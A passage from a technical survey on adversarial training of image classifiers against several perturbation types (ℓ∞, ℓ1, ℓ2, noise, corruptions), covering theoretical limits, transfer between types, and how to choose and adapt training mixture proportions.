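where x₀ is the strong feature. For an input labelled +1, the weak features contribute 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the ℓ∞ budget is now 0.03 and the ℓ1 budget is 3. The ℓ∞ attack subtracts 6, which leaves an average score of 3 + 4 − 6 = 1 when the strong feature is right. The ℓ1 attack reverses the strong feature, which leaves −3 + 4 = 1, and the rest of its budget hardly matters. The sign function limits the damage, because the strong feature can't contribute less than −3 however far the attack moves it. The classifier gets about 65% of inputs right under both attacks, although an attacker who combines the two types can still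 defeat it.

The smaller ℓ∞ budget makes this possible. A budget of 0.03 moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.01, so the attacked features no longer look exactly like those of the opposite class.

### Rotations and shifts

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the strong feature vary slightly around y. The weak features all have the same distribution, so shuffling them has no effect, and a rotation or shift matters only because it moves the strong feature. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, the strong feature can land in N = 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

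A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring all 49 positions, but then it depends entirely on the weak features, which the ℓ∞ attack reverses. It also cannot reliably find the strong feature by searching those positions, because the strong feature is only about 1 in size, and weak features vary so much that about eight of the other 48 exceed 1 by chance.

By Theorem 2, the average error is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), so robustness to one type and robustness to the other are nearly mutually exclusive when N is large. For N = 49, with η = 2/√d and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that every classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. Yet a separate classifier for each type can keep the error against that type below 10%.

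### What the task can show about photographs

These theorems don't show that photographs contain such a conflict. Tramèr and Boneh say that distributions like this one are much simpler than real data and aren't necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics of images, which behave like the features in the task.

In Theorem 1, the attacks make inputs from opposite classes indistinguishable, so even a person would have to guess. For photographs, however, researchers usually choose perturbation budgets that leave the correct label obvious to a person. If people can classify the images under both attacks, some classifier can too, and the limit of one half doesn't apply. The features a network learns may still conflict, but researchers can only measure how much through experiments.

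### Networks trained on one perturbation type

The table gives robust accuracies, in percent, for Tramèr and Boneh's networks. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the MNIST perturbation budgets are 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. The CIFAR-10 budgets are 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1, and there are no ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.0 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
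| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 11.3 | 12.1 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 71.0 | – | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 53.4 | – | 66.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but only 16.4% against the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1. Training on ℓ∞ transferred poorly to ℓ1 but did not reduce robustness to it, since the ordinary network had 0% accuracy against ℓ1. Training on ℓ1 transferred much better, with a union accuracy of 53.1%. Transfer was weaker between ℓ∞ and rotations and shifts. The ℓ∞-trained network averaged 40.0% accuracy over ℓ∞ and rotation attacks, which implies about 9% against rotations, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary network. Training on rotations gave 0.0% accuracy against ℓ∞.

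The MNIST networks show one way a defence can be specific to a norm. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and the first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network learned filters that don't respond to a pixel until its value exceeds 0.3. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past that threshold, but an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack can do so by concentrating its changes on a few pixels.

The thresholds also mask gradients, because a filter that is switched off has a gradient of zero. Gradient-based attacks can therefore overstate how well ℓ∞ robustness transfers to ℓ2. The ℓ∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

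Other CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ training agree. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) reports that an ℓ∞-trained network has 48.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255, 59.8% against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 0.5, and 7.7% against ℓ1 perturbations of radius 12.

The evidence on ℓ1 training is less consistent. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, found that an ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. But Tramèr and Boneh measured 53.4% against ℓ∞, and Croce and Hein found that ℓ1 training gives good robustness to ℓ2. Xiao and colleagues' network also had 89.84% accuracy against ℓ1, which is suspiciously high, so their ℓ1 attack may have been weak. According to Tramèr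 and Boneh, the standard ℓ1 version of PGD is inefficient because it changes only one pixel value per step. They also found that training on their own ℓ1 attack failed to give general robustness until they varied how many values it changed at each step.

### Does transfer require the budgets to overlap?

One possible explanation for poor transfer is that the sets of allowed perturbations overlap very little. In *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) show that if an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ2 ball have the same volume, the fraction of that volume they share shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. They conclude that a defence against one type of perturbation can't be expected to protect against the other.

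Their experiment shows more transfer than this argument suggests. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 0.8 in ℓ2, the ℓ2 attack produced no images within the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ∞-trained network still classified 37% of them correctly, compared with 0% for an unprotected network. The ℓ2-trained network also reached 37% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack. Volume is a poor predictor of transfer because attacks don't pick perturbations at random, and a network can learn features that remain useful outside the perturbation set it trained on.

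After ℓ∞ training, the average largest pixel change in the ℓ2 attack rose from 0.075 to 0.2. The attack had to concentrate its perturbation on fewer pixels, as expected if ℓ∞ training had removed the weaknesses that many small changes exploit. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one ℓ1 attack. Any cap on the largest pixel change reduced that attack's success against ℓ∞-trained networks too much. A second ℓ1 attack remained effective under a cap, so the pattern may depend on the attack.

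### Harmful transfer

The clearest early evidence that training against one perturbation type can weaken robustness to another comes from Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one type of attack, and tested them with 32 attacks, covering five types at six or seven budgets each. The types were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, changes to the image's JPEG representation, and elastic deformations, which move pixels smoothly as if stretching the image.

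Training on large elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against large elastic deformations and lowered it against all the other types. Such comparisons need testing at many budgets, because at a single budget one type can look harmful or ineffective just because its attack is stronger. Kang and colleagues also found that ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all other attacks. This fits the linear case, in which ℓ2 training is a compromise between concentrated and spread-out weights.

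In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network for three epochs on each of several perturbation types in turn. Training on ℓp perturbations improved robustness to most "semantic" types, such as fog, snow and blur, but training on most semantic types lowered ℓp robustness. Training on JPEG perturbations reduced robustness to other types the most. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations moderately improved robustness to ℓ2, but training on ℓ2 reduced robustness to ℓ∞.

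Some of this asymmetry may come from the starting point. Let R_i be the average loss under attack type i, and g_i its gradient with respect to the parameters. A small training step of size γ on type j changes R_i by

$$R_i(\theta-\gamma g_j)-R_i(\theta)\approx-\gamma\,g_i^{\top}g_j$$

This first-order effect is the same if i and j are swapped, so it can't explain why one direction helps and the other hurts. But a network already trained against ℓ∞ is probably near a minimum of the ℓ∞ loss, where the gradient is small and almost any large change to its parameters raises the loss. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute much of the damage to large parameter changes. A network trained from scratch might show a different pattern.

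### When one type covers another

Transfer is guaranteed when one set of perturbations contains another. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε∞ has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε∞√d, so the ℓ2 budget contains the ℓ∞ budget whenever

$$\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt d\le\varepsilon_2$$

*S2O* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 networks with two combinations of budgets. One is 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so these ℓ∞ perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.43. They are all within the ℓ2 budget, so the ℓ∞ type adds nothing to the union. The other combination has 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.5 in ℓ2. Its ℓ∞ perturbations can have an ℓ2 norm as high as 1.74, so some fall slightly outside the ℓ2 budget.

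Two types can also cover a third that neither contains. Suppose a linear classifier gives the correct label a score of m and resists both an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack, so that ε∞‖w‖₁ and ε₁max|wᵢ| are both below m. The square of ‖w‖₂ is never larger than ‖w‖₁ times max|wᵢ|, so

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty\varepsilon_1}\;\|w\|_2<m$$

The classifier therefore resists every ℓ2 attack with a budget up to √(ε∞ε₁). For the common CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, this is 0.61, more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) proves a general version for all norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. If the classifier isn't assumed to be linear, the guaranteed ℓ2 budget is only about 0.22. Croce and Hein conjecture that the larger value holds approximately for neural networks, many of which are linear within small regions, and they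 use this idea in a method for training on several perturbation types.

### Choosing which types to include

A mixture doesn't need a perturbation type that the others already cover. Arithmetic can show whether all the perturbations one type allows are also allowed by another. Other cases need an experiment that trains one network on each type and tests every network on all of them. On MNIST, the network trained on ℓ2 has 68.0% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks, not far below the 78.5% from training on ℓ1, so adding ℓ1 to a mixture that contains ℓ2 is unlikely to help much against ℓ1. The ℓ2-trained network has only 0.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, so a mixture without ℓ∞ would leave the classifier vulnerable to them.

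If training on a perturbation type reduces robustness to the others, as with large elastic deformations, that type should be in the training mixture only if attackers could plausibly use it. Types left out of training because others cover them should still be tested. The linear argument is only approximate for deep networks, and testing on a type can reveal that the attack used in training was too weak, even if another type contains it.

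## Which fixed proportions work when several perturbation types are mixed?

Published experiments don't support any single set of proportions. One successful entry to the AAAI competition used 60% adversarial images, while another used 20%. On CIFAR-10, dividing training between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks keeps most of the robustness that training on each alone gives. The best training proportions can differ from those expected in use, so a practitioner has to search for them. With three perturbation types, about seven training runs are enough for a first estimate.

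### Training weights and test frequencies

Training on a fixed mixture aims to minimise

$$\sum_i w_iR_i(\theta),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where wᵢ is the weight of type i and Rᵢ is the classifier's error on it. Clean images can count as one of the types. During training, the average loss stands in for the error, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient.

Let qᵢ be the share of type i among the inputs expected in use. Setting wᵢ = qᵢ would be best by definition if training could minimise the true errors directly. It can't, because it has limited examples, uses a loss instead of a count of mistakes, and often uses a different attack from the one the classifier will face.

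Differences in difficulty can change the best weights. Suppose types A and B are equally common in use, and the error on each is a constant divided by its number of training examples. If the constant for A is four times the constant for B, and A has share s of the training data, the total error is proportional to

$$\frac4s+\frac1{1-s}$$

This is 10 for an even split but only 9 when A has two thirds of the data.

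Now suppose that each A example also helps with B, half as much as a B example would. The second term becomes 1/(1 − s/2), and the total is lowest at s = 1, where it equals 6. The best training set then has no B examples, even though half the inputs in deployment are of type B.

A type's best weight can also be lower than its frequency, because training on it can interfere with robustness to other types. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on large elastic deformations lowered accuracy against the other attacks.

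The loss also skews the mixture, because harder examples have more influence on the parameters. If a logistic classifier assigns the wrong label an average probability of 0.5 on ℓ∞-perturbed images and 0.1 on noisy ones, equal weights give the ℓ∞-perturbed images about five times the influence.

### Three ways to apply a proportion

The simplest way to mix perturbation types in fixed proportions is to assign each image one type. With 50,000 images and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the three types get 10,000, 10,000 and 30,000 images. This is the only option for a stored dataset. If the training loop computes new perturbations each epoch, it can also draw a new type for each image.

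A second way is to perturb every image with every type and average the losses, which Tramèr and Boneh call the "avg" strategy. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes it as training on one larger adversarial dataset. The original strategy weights each type equally, but the same method allows unequal weights.

The third way is to draw one perturbation type for each batch. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, call this stochastic adversarial training and draw each type with equal probability. They conjecture that training needs to cover all the types but need not use them all at once.

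As Xiao and colleagues point out, averaging and per-batch sampling are two algorithms for the same objective, which suits an attacker who picks a type at random. They differ in cost and in how much the gradient varies from one batch to the next. Let V be the average variance of the gradient among examples of the same type, and B the weighted variance of the types' mean gradients. For n types, batches of m images and K attack steps:

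| Method | Gradient computations per image | Variance of the batch gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One type drawn for each image | K + 1 | (V + B)/m |
| Average over all types | n(K + 1) | at most V/m |
| One type drawn for each batch | K + 1 | V/m + B |

A larger batch doesn't reduce B when every image in the batch has the same perturbation type. For example, if two equally weighted types have mean gradients of 0.3 and −0.1 on a single parameter, B is 0.04. With V = 1 and m = 128, drawing a type for each image gives a gradient variance of 0.008, while drawing one type for each batch gives 0.048, about six times as much.

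Averaging the two gradients for each image gives a variance of 0.006 if their correlation is 0.5. But it doubles the computation, and the same computation could process a batch of 256 images with one type each, which gives a variance of 0.004. So when training computes new perturbations as it goes, drawing a type for each image is usually the most efficient choice. Per-batch sampling is easier to program, and its extra variance partly averages out over many batches.

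Madaan and colleagues report that training on several perturbation types takes about four times as much compute as training on one, and that per-batch sampling made their training about four times faster.

### Ten mixtures of noise and adversarial images

Liu and colleagues tested ten mixed versions of CIFAR-10, each with 50,000 images. Every version had 10,000 images with Gaussian noise and 10,000 with salt-and-pepper noise. The table shows the makeup of the other 30,000 images in each version.

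| Mixture | Clean images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30,000 FGSM at 8/255 |
| 2 | 0 | 30,000 FGSM at 12/255 |
| 3 | 0 | 30,000 FGSM at 16/255 |
| 4 | 0 | 30,000 PGD at 8/255 |
| 5 | 0 | 30,000 PGD at 12/255 |
| 6 | 0 | 30,000 PGD at 16/255 |
| 7 | 0 | 10,000 FGSM at each of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 10,000 FGSM at each of 8/255 and 12/255 |
| 9 | 0 | 10,000 PGD at each of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 |
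| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 PGD at each of 8/255 and 12/255 |

Mixture 4 had the highest competition score, and all the PGD mixtures scored relatively well. This fits the single-generator results, where PGD at 8/255 beat the larger PGD budgets and every FGSM setting.

The experiment provides better evidence about which generator to use than about which proportions to use. The adversarial share was only ever 60% or 40%, and the two random noises were always 20% each. When the adversarial share fell from 60% to 40%, clean images always replaced the adversarial ones, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of clean images from the harm of having fewer adversarial ones. Mixture 4 was the best of the few mixtures tested, and an untested one could easily be better.

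One option would be to cut each type of random noise from 20% to 10%. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that about 10% was enough for robustness to a given type of noise, though the rest of their training images were clean.

Two other details make the ranking less reliable. Liu and colleagues compared the mixtures on the competition's test images, so the best mixture's score is probably slightly too high. Periodic restarts of the learning rate raised the scores of the three best mixtures by 2% to 3%, so small differences between proportions may depend on the training schedule. The team's entry came eighth and scored 20.03% above the baseline.

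### A mixture with four times as many corrupted images

Zhong and colleagues used a dataset of 50,000 images, with no clean images, 10,000 adversarial ones and 40,000 corrupted ones (a ratio of 0:1:4). Each corrupted image had one of 14 kinds of damage, chosen at random, including rain, snow, frost and Gaussian noise, so each kind made up about 6% of the dataset.

For each adversarial image, they computed one perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and another with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, then added the two. The sum can exceed both budgets. They used 300 attack steps, an ensemble of five networks, and several techniques that help perturbations transfer to other networks.

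In the competition's first stage, the dataset scored 98.96 against a baseline of 75.23 and came third. In the second, it scored 85.19 against 63.31 and came fourth.

Zhong and colleagues start from the principle that a network does best when its training and test data follow the same distribution. Their best ratio departs from this principle, since clean images counted for a third of the score but were absent from the training set. One reason they give is that clean images were rare in the test set, but that didn't reduce their weight in the score. Their other reason, that perturbed images still carry information about clean ones, is more convincing because such transfer makes leaving clean images out of training reasonable.

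In Zhong and colleagues' own tests on the second-stage images, training on the mixture lowered PreActResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 98.7% to 93.3%, but raised it from 62.8% to 83.9% on corrupted images and from 33.8% to 58.3% on adversarial ones. Liu and colleagues' network, trained only on Gaussian noise, did better on adversarial images (64.3%) but much worse on corrupted ones (69.7%). The advantage of Zhong and colleagues' dataset therefore seems to come mainly from its variety of corruptions, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different training methods.

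The accuracies may also be inflated. Zhong and colleagues removed 10,000 images at random from all 60,000 in CIFAR-10, including its test set. If the competition's test images came from that test set, as Liu and colleagues say, the originals of about five sixths of them were available for training.

Zhong and colleagues say that 0:1:4 was their best ratio in the competition but give no scores for the other ratios. Both teams beat the baseline by a wide margin with very different shares of adversarial data, which suggests that the score isn't very sensitive to that share. This isn't strong evidence, because the datasets also differed in almost everything else.

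### Combining random noises

When dividing a dataset between types of random noise, it helps to count types with similar effects as one. Gaussian, speckle and Poisson noise were largely interchangeable in Akbiyik's experiments, so equal shares for these three and salt-and-pepper noise would in effect give 75% of the data to one kind of noise and 25% to the other. He suggests either alternating Gaussian with salt-and-pepper noise or filtering salt-and-pepper noise out of the inputs. He prefers filtering because it keeps training simple.

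Ferianc and colleagues gave each noise its own probability of being active in a batch. These probabilities need not add up to 1, because several noises can be active in the same batch. With two noises at 50% each, a quarter of the batches have both and a quarter have neither. Setting a probability to 0 removes a noise that conflicts with the others.

They combined the best two or three noises for each task and ranked the results against training without noise. The table shows the average improvement in rank, so higher is better. "Reused" means that each noise kept the settings that worked best for it alone, and "retuned" means that they searched for the settings jointly, with 50 trials.

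| Combination | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Two noises, reused | 4.75 | 5.24 |
| Two noises, retuned | 4.34 | 5.00 |
| Three noises, reused | 3.69 | 4.43 |
| Three noises, retuned | 3.30 | 2.59 |

Adding a third noise made the results worse on average, and so did retuning all the settings together. Ferianc and colleagues think a joint search would need many more trials. The ranks cover calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy) as well as error, and some of the noises act inside the network, so the results don't translate directly into proportions of perturbed images. Still, the results suggest starting with few perturbation types.

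Araujo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with an equal mixture of Gaussian and uniform noise, and also added noise at test time. The mixture gave lower accuracy than uniform noise alone, both on clean images (84% against 87%) and under all three of their attacks.

### Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks

Mixtures of adversarial perturbations have clearer benefits. Araujo and colleagues also trained a wide residual network on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 PGD examples, choosing between them at random with equal probability. It reached 40% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 55% against ℓ2 attacks. Training on ℓ∞ alone gave 43% and 37%, and training on ℓ2 alone gave 37% and 52%. Clean accuracy was lower for the mixture, at 80% compared with 85% for either norm alone.

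All three networks had 0% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that causes an error. Araujo and colleagues conclude that mixed training has little practical use. That may be too harsh, because they don't report whether the perturbations that caused the mixed network's errors stayed within the ℓ2 bound used to train it.

Mixed training took two days instead of one. The description suggests that the mixed run computed both perturbations and then discarded one, which would double the computation spent on the attack for no benefit. Choosing the norm first would have avoided this.

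### Drawing a norm for each batch

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the choice of optimiser, but it also compares mixed and single-norm training under otherwise equal conditions. Mixed training drew either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 perturbations for each batch. For one large network, it took 51 hours 59 minutes, about the same as training on a single norm. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for PreActResNet-18 trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

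| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 79.2 | 40.8 | 64.9 | 52.2 | 40.4 |
| ℓ∞ only | 78.6 | 45.8 | 58.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| ℓ1 only | 84.1 | 17.1 | 59.2 | 53.1 | 17.1 |
| ℓ2 only | 87.6 | 25.9 | 65.5 | 25.0 | 20.5 |

The mixture scores 5 points below the best single-norm network against ℓ∞ attacks and only 1 point below the best against ℓ1 attacks. Against ℓ2 attacks, it comes within a point of ℓ2 training without using any ℓ2 examples. This agrees with the previous section's argument that robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 can cover ℓ2, so ℓ2 examples would probably add little to this mixture.

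How much mixing helps depends heavily on the network. On the vision transformer ViT-B, ℓ∞ training alone gave 32.6% accuracy against ℓ1 and a union accuracy of 28.1%. Mixing raised the union accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 29.6%, whereas on PreActResNet-18 it gained 32 points over ℓ∞ training. Proportions that work for one architecture are therefore only a starting point for another.

### Searching with few runs

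A fine grid quickly requires too many training runs. In steps of 10%, there are 66 ways to divide a dataset between three types and 286 ways to divide it between four. A coarse grid for three types needs seven runs: one on each type alone, one on each pair in equal parts, and one on all three in equal parts. Networks already trained on single types to test which types transfer can serve as the first three runs.

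The search should measure accuracy on each type separately and then combine the results using the frequencies expected in use:

$$J(w)=\sum_i q_i\,\mathrm{Acc}_i(w)$$

If the expected frequencies change later, J can be recomputed without training another network.

A response curve estimates accuracy between the grid points. For two types, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, a simple version is

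$$\mathrm{Acc}(w)=a_1w+a_2(1-w)+b\,w(1-w)$$

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies after training on each type alone, and b is four times the amount by which the even mixture beats their average. With three types, the curve has three a terms and three b terms, so six runs determine its coefficients and the seventh can check the fit.

Yan and colleagues' results for PreActResNet-18 give a worked example, assuming that they drew the two norms equally often. With w as the weight on ℓ∞,

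$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty=45.8w+17.1(1-w)+37.5w(1-w)$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}_1=8.1w+53.1(1-w)+86.4w(1-w)$$

If 80% of the test attacks are ℓ∞ and 20% are ℓ1, the highest estimated accuracy is 44.1%, at w = 0.65. Matching the training weight to the test frequency, w = 0.8, gives 43.0%. If the two attacks are equally common, the best weight is 0.43, which gives 46.8%, but the even mixture is almost as good at 46.5%.

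These curves can help choose the mixture for the next run, but they shouldn't be used to predict its accuracy. The second curve rises to 58% at w = 0.24, about 5 points above the accuracy of the network trained only on ℓ1. This rise is probably an artefact of fitting a curve to three points, and one or two more runs near the estimated best mixture would test it. There's little point in searching more finely than that, because with 5,000 validation images an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.7 points from sampling alone, and random differences between training runs add to it.

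The validation images should come from outside the training set, with fresh perturbations in the proportions expected in use. Accuracy on these images should also determine which checkpoint to keep. Yan and colleagues chose checkpoints by ℓ∞ robustness, even for networks trained on ℓ1. Their ℓ1-trained WideResNet had 33.3% accuracy against ℓ1 at the chosen checkpoint and 51.0% at the end of training, so comparing methods at the chosen checkpoint would badly underrate ℓ1 training.

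The results of Ferianc and colleagues suggest that, to save computing time, it's reasonable to tune each perturbation type's budget or noise strength separately, then vary only the proportions. They also stopped unpromising trials early, which is riskier with adversarial training because robustness can collapse late in training. In one of Yan and colleagues' mixed runs, which used the Muon optimiser, ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.7% at the chosen checkpoint to 11.1% at the end, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%.

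## Can the proportions be set automatically during training?

The proportions can be adjusted automatically during training, but the best-known rules move them in opposite directions. Min-max weighting increases the share of the perturbation type with the higher loss, while smoothness weighting decreases it. Other methods change the loss or the network instead, so that training on one type does less damage to robustness against the others. On CIFAR-10, three such methods have raised union accuracy by two to five percentage points over equal weights. None of these methods uses the frequencies expected in deployment, so someone who knows those frequencies still needs the search in the previous section.

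### More weight on the harder type

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, treat the weights as a second set of variables. The network's parameters θ move to lower the weighted loss, and the weights w move to raise it. For n perturbation types, with Lᵢ as the loss under the worst perturbation of type i, the objective is

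$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n w_iL_i(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w-\frac{\mathbf 1}{n}\Big\|_2^2\Big],\qquad w_i\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i w_i=1$$

The allowed weights form a set called the probability simplex. Without the last term in the brackets, the maximum always puts all the weight on one type, and training becomes unstable. The penalty γ pulls the weights towards equality. As γ goes to zero, training uses only the type with the highest loss, and as γ grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary averaging.

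Each round of training has three steps:

1. Update θ by an ordinary training step on the weighted loss.
2. Take several PGD steps on the perturbations. At each one, also change every weight from wᵢ to wᵢ + η[Lᵢ − γ(wᵢ − 1/n)], where η is a step size.
3. After each change, return the weights to the simplex by subtracting the same number from all of them and replacing any negative result with zero. The number is whatever makes the weights sum to 1.

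Suppose there are two types with losses of 1.0 and 0.6, and the weights start at 0.5 each. With γ = 1 and η = 0.1, the first change gives 0.60 and 0.56. Subtracting 0.08 from both gives 0.52 and 0.48. The next round of the same arithmetic gives 0.538 and 0.462. If the losses stayed fixed, the weights would settle where the bracket is largest:

$$w_1=\frac12+\frac{L_1-L_2}{2\gamma}=\frac12+\frac{0.2}{\gamma}$$

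| γ | Weight on the harder type | Weight on the easier type |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 or less | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The right γ depends on the scale of the losses. If training reduces both losses tenfold, to 0.1 and 0.06, the weights at γ = 1 are 0.52 and 0.48, almost equal again. A fixed γ therefore adjusts the weights less as the network improves.

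The maximisation in the paper's training formula is also separate for each example, so the method doesn't find one best set of proportions for the whole dataset. At γ = 1, an image with losses of 0.2 and 0.9 would get weights of 0.15 and 0.85, while the image in the example above gets 0.7 and 0.3. At γ = 0, the method trains on the worst perturbation type for each image, which the next section covers.

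The weight updates take almost no computation, but every image needs an attack of every type, so the total computation is about the same as for averaging. Wang and colleagues prove that a related procedure for generating attacks converges, but they describe convergence in training as an open question.

The penalty doesn't have to pull the weights towards equality. Someone who expects 80% ℓ∞ attacks and 20% ℓ1 attacks could replace 1/n with those shares, and γ would then control how far training may depart from them. This variation is untested, but it would again take the expected attack frequencies into account.

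### How much do min-max weights help?

The first experiments trained two small MNIST networks against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.2 and ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2.0. The table shows accuracy in percent against the stronger of the two attacks, a measure close to union accuracy.

| Training | Fully connected network | LeNet (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 66.3 | 78.8 |
| ℓ2 only | 69.1 | 84.1 |
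| Equal weights | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| Min-max weights | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Equal weights, diverse attacks | 74.1 | 85.4 |
| Min-max weights, diverse attacks | 74.3 | 85.5 |

Min-max weights beat equal weights by 1.2 and 0.5 points. The last two rows add a term that pushes the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks to use different directions. For two attacks whose gradients have a cosine of c, the term is log(1 − c²), which reaches its maximum of zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Adding this term while keeping equal weights helped more than switching to min-max weights without it. With the term included, switching to min-max weights added less than 0.2 points.

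Wang and colleagues also varied the ℓ2 budget used in training from 0.2 to 5.6. The weight on the ℓ2 attack rose with its budget, as it was designed to. But neither min-max weighting nor averaging was always best when the two attacks differed greatly in strength. They attribute this to the large overlap between the two perturbation sets.

A later version of the work, *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, reports much larger gains on a harder test. The test uses three perturbation types on MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2.0 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. MSD, in the third row, is a worst-case method explained in the next section.

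| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| Worst type for each image | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| Min-max weights | 98.3 | 76.1 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

Networks trained on a single perturbation type had union accuracies between 0.0% and 3.7%. Because MNIST networks can mask their gradients, the tests included attacks that don't rely on them. AutoAttack lowered the union accuracy for min-max weights to 59.3%, still above equal weights (30.5%) and MSD (55.9%).

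It's hard to attribute all of that 29-point gain to the weights. The min-max objective reduces to equal weighting when γ is very large and to worst-type training when γ is zero, yet an intermediate setting beat both by more than 20 points. A moderate γ may make training more stable, as Wang and colleagues argue, but differences in how each method computed its attacks could also have contributed. Running the same code with a very large γ would help separate the two explanations.

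### More weight on the easier type

Xiao and colleagues start from the average loss over perturbation types instead of the worst one, and arrive at the opposite adjustment. Their argument is based on smoothness, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. If the gradient for type i changes by at most sᵢ times the distance moved, training can safely take steps of up to 1/sᵢ on that type. With a single step size for the averaged loss, the safe limit is 1 divided by the average of the sᵢ.

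For example, if two types have s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 4, a common step can be at most 1/2.5 = 0.4. Separate steps can be 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625, so training can move faster overall without exceeding the limit for either type.

The effect on test error comes from a stability analysis, which asks how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. A small change implies that training error and test error are close. With N examples, T steps and an average step size α, Xiao and colleagues bound the excess error by

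$$\underbrace{\frac{2G^2T\alpha}{N}}_{\text{generalisation}}+\underbrace{\frac{D^2}{2T\alpha}+\frac{G^2\alpha}{2}}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{C\,\frac{\sum_i|\alpha-\alpha_i|}{\alpha}}_{\text{unequal steps}}$$

Here G is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the parameters, D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and C is a constant. A larger α lowers only the term with D², which matters most when training is short. It raises the two terms with G², and unequal steps add the last term. The bound is better, as Xiao and colleagues claim, only if the decrease in the D² term outweighs these increases. The proof assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

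In practice nobody knows the sᵢ, so the algorithm estimates them from the losses. A step of size α becomes, for type i,

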